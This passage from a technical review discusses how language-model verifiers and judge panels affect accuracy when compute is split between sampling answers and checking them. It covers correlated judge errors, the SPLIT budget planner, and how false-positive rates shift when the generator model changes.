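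The harm was small, however. Nine calls lowered the ceiling on 61% of the problems, but the average ceiling barely changed, and measured accuracy changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 percentage points. On GPQA, nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised accuracy by 1.2 points with 4 samples and 4.8 points with 64.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much judges' errors overlap. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority view of 100 people taken as the right answer. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. The nine votes contained about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, and on two other sets of questions the best member beat the panel by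 2.5 and 6.5 points. Weighting the votes better closed at most 11% of the gap to what independent judges would have achieved.

Judges from different companies can still make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56. The three judges are therefore worth 1.4 independent ones by the usual formula, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation.

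Adding weaker open models to a panel of frontier models made the panel's errors more independent but did not always improve its decisions. A mixed panel of eleven, equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, reached 91.5% accuracy, while the three frontier judges alone reached 93.3%. On a second data set, about safety, the mixed panel did better, 71.3% to 68.0%. Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number of judges does not predict the accuracy of a majority vote, and recommend using a small set of trusted examples to choose the voting rule.

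### A planner for splitting the budget

Extra checks also use compute that could pay for more samples. If a judge call costs as much as an answer, a budget of 100 pays for 50 answers with one call each, or 10 answers with nine calls each. Iyengar compared ways of dividing such a budget on public data, with a planner called SPLIT that works as follows:

1. Take half of the problems and 32 answers to each, and record which answers are right and which the verifier accepts.
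2. Estimate how much difficulty varies between problems, how often the verifier errs in each direction, and how strongly errors coincide across models and across repeated checks.
3. Predict the accuracy of every allowed way to spend the budget, and choose the best.
4. Test this choice on the other half of the problems, against the choice that turned out best in hindsight.

The planner chose either a single language model or a mixture of two, and one, three, five or nine checks per answer. The budget then determined the number of samples. For software issues, the planner instead chose how strict the verifier should be. An answer from an 8-billion-parameter model used 1 unit of the budget and one from a 70-billion-parameter model used about 9, in proportion to size, while running unit tests used none.

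The table shows how many percentage points each rule lost relative to the best choice in hindsight.

| Rule | MATH, simulated verifier | CodeContests, public tests | MATH-500, judges | GPQA, judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPLIT | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| SPLIT, assuming independent errors | 1.69 | 1.46 | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| Always the strongest model | 12.35 | 0.94 | | |
| Equal shares for all models | 16.73 | 2.33 | | |
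| Most accurate model per unit of cost | 19.81 | 3.74 | | |
| One judge call per answer | | | 0.10 | 2.58 |
| Nine judge calls per answer | | | 1.69 | 3.84 |

On MATH-500, the best use of the budget was to draw more answers and judge each one once. On GPQA, judging each answer more than once helped, but judging it nine times left too little of the budget for sampling and did worse than judging it once.

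The large losses on MATH are weaker evidence against the strongest model than they seem. With a budget below 9 units, a rule that always uses the 70-billion-parameter model cannot generate even one answer, so it submits nothing. With 4 units, the planner drew three answers from the 8-billion-parameter model and reached 36%. At large budgets, the strongest model was close to the best choice. On CodeContests, it did not trail the planner by a statistically significant margin, and it beat the planner by about half a point when the units charged per sample rose more slowly with model size. The MATH verifier was also simulated, and it accepted 90% of right answers and on average 10% of wrong ones.

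For software issues from SWE-bench Verified, the best verifier strictness depended on the number of attempts. The planner used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more. It lost 0.33 points, while a fixed threshold of 0.5 lost 2.62. With two or more attempts, submitting the change with the highest verifier score did better than any of the thresholds, and with 16 attempts it beat the best threshold by 4.4 points.

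Mixing models helps only if the second model does better on the problems that the first still fails. On MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B mostly fail on the same problems, and on 38 of the 128, each model succeeds less than 5% of the time. The best mixture gained 1.6 points, but it would have gained 5 if the models' failures were independent.

### Moving attempts between problems and improving the verifier

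Stopping at the first accepted answer also saves compute. In a simulation based on CodeContests, Iyengar used the saved compute on unsolved problems, which raised accuracy by 0.56 points on average.

Reallocating attempts between problems depends on a verifier that rarely accepts wrong answers. *Give Up to Get More* (2026) compares a policy that uses past results to choose which problems get more attempts with one that gives every problem equal turns. On MATH with the small model Pythia-1.4B, the adaptive policy gained 11.1 points with an error-free verifier, 6.7 points when the verifier accepted 2% of wrong answers, and only 0.6 points at 5%. When the verifier rejected 20% of right answers, the gain was 12.1 points. A false rejection leads to another attempt, but a false acceptance leaves the problem with a wrong answer and no further attempts.

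Extra verification helps most when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. In deep search, for example, an agent looks through many web pages for an answer that it can then confirm quickly. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) reports that going from 8 searches to 32 with GLM-4.5, and taking the most common answer, raised accuracy from 35.7% to 40.8% but took about 560 more tool calls. Adding a verifier raised accuracy more for the same number of calls.

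Another approach combines many weak verifiers into one score. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) does this with a system called Weaver. For an 8-billion-parameter model on college-level MMLU questions, Weaver's fitted curve levels off at 84% as samples increase, compared with 72% for majority voting and 99% for coverage. On MMLU-Pro, however, a naive ensemble of the verifiers levels off slightly higher than Weaver, at 72% against 69%. Weaver's combined score also did well on MATH-500 but worse than a single judge call on GPQA. *FUSE* (2026) combines verifiers without any labeled answers and accounts for the dependence between them, which simple voting rules ignore.

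### Changing the generator but keeping the verifier

A verifier's false-positive rate also depends on which model wrote the answers. On HumanEval+, the rate rose with the model's accuracy, and Iyengar found the same pattern on MBPP+ and CodeContests. Part of the increase may be due to the exercises rather than the programs, since a strong model's few mistakes may be mostly on exercises with poor tests.

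Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, reduced this problem by comparing models only on problems that every model got wrong at least once. They used 15 language models both to write answers and to judge them. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Weaker models tended to make visible slips, such as contradicting themselves, while stronger ones tended to make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it.

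These two rejection rates correspond to false-positive rates of 32% and 83%. Suppose a developer replaces the weaker model with the stronger one, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers from both. The success rates in the table are invented.

| Generator | Right answers before checking | False-positive rate | Right answers among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 30% | 32% | 55% |
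| New model, old false-positive rate | 60% | 32% | 81% |
| New model, new false-positive rate | 60% | 83% | 62% |

A developer who assumed the verifier's false-positive rate had not changed would expect 81% of accepted answers to be correct, but only 62% would be. The verifier added 25 points to the old model's accuracy but adds only 2 to the new one's. If the new model were right 40% of the time, 42% of accepted answers would be correct, which is lower than with the old model even though the new model is right more often. It would have to be right about 53% of the time to match the old system.

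In their main example, Zhou and colleagues found that the gap narrowed but did not reverse. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B led Gemma2-9B by 10.3 points before checking and 2.5 points after GPT-4o filtered both models' answers.

Anyone who changes the generator should therefore measure the verifier again on the new model's own wrong answers. Wrong answers from the old model, or handwritten errors, may be much easier to detect. If the verifier gives a score, adjusting the threshold may be enough. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted more of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct than from the 8-billion-parameter version. When Iyengar set the threshold separately for each generator so that 90% of its right answers passed, only 9 of the 19 accepted more of the larger model's wrong answers.

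Unit tests have no threshold to adjust, so the developer has to write tests that catch the new model's mistakes. Switching to a larger judge may not help. Zhou and colleagues found that, when the generator was strong, judging with either GPT-4o or the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B improved accuracy by at most about 10 points, though newer judges may do better.
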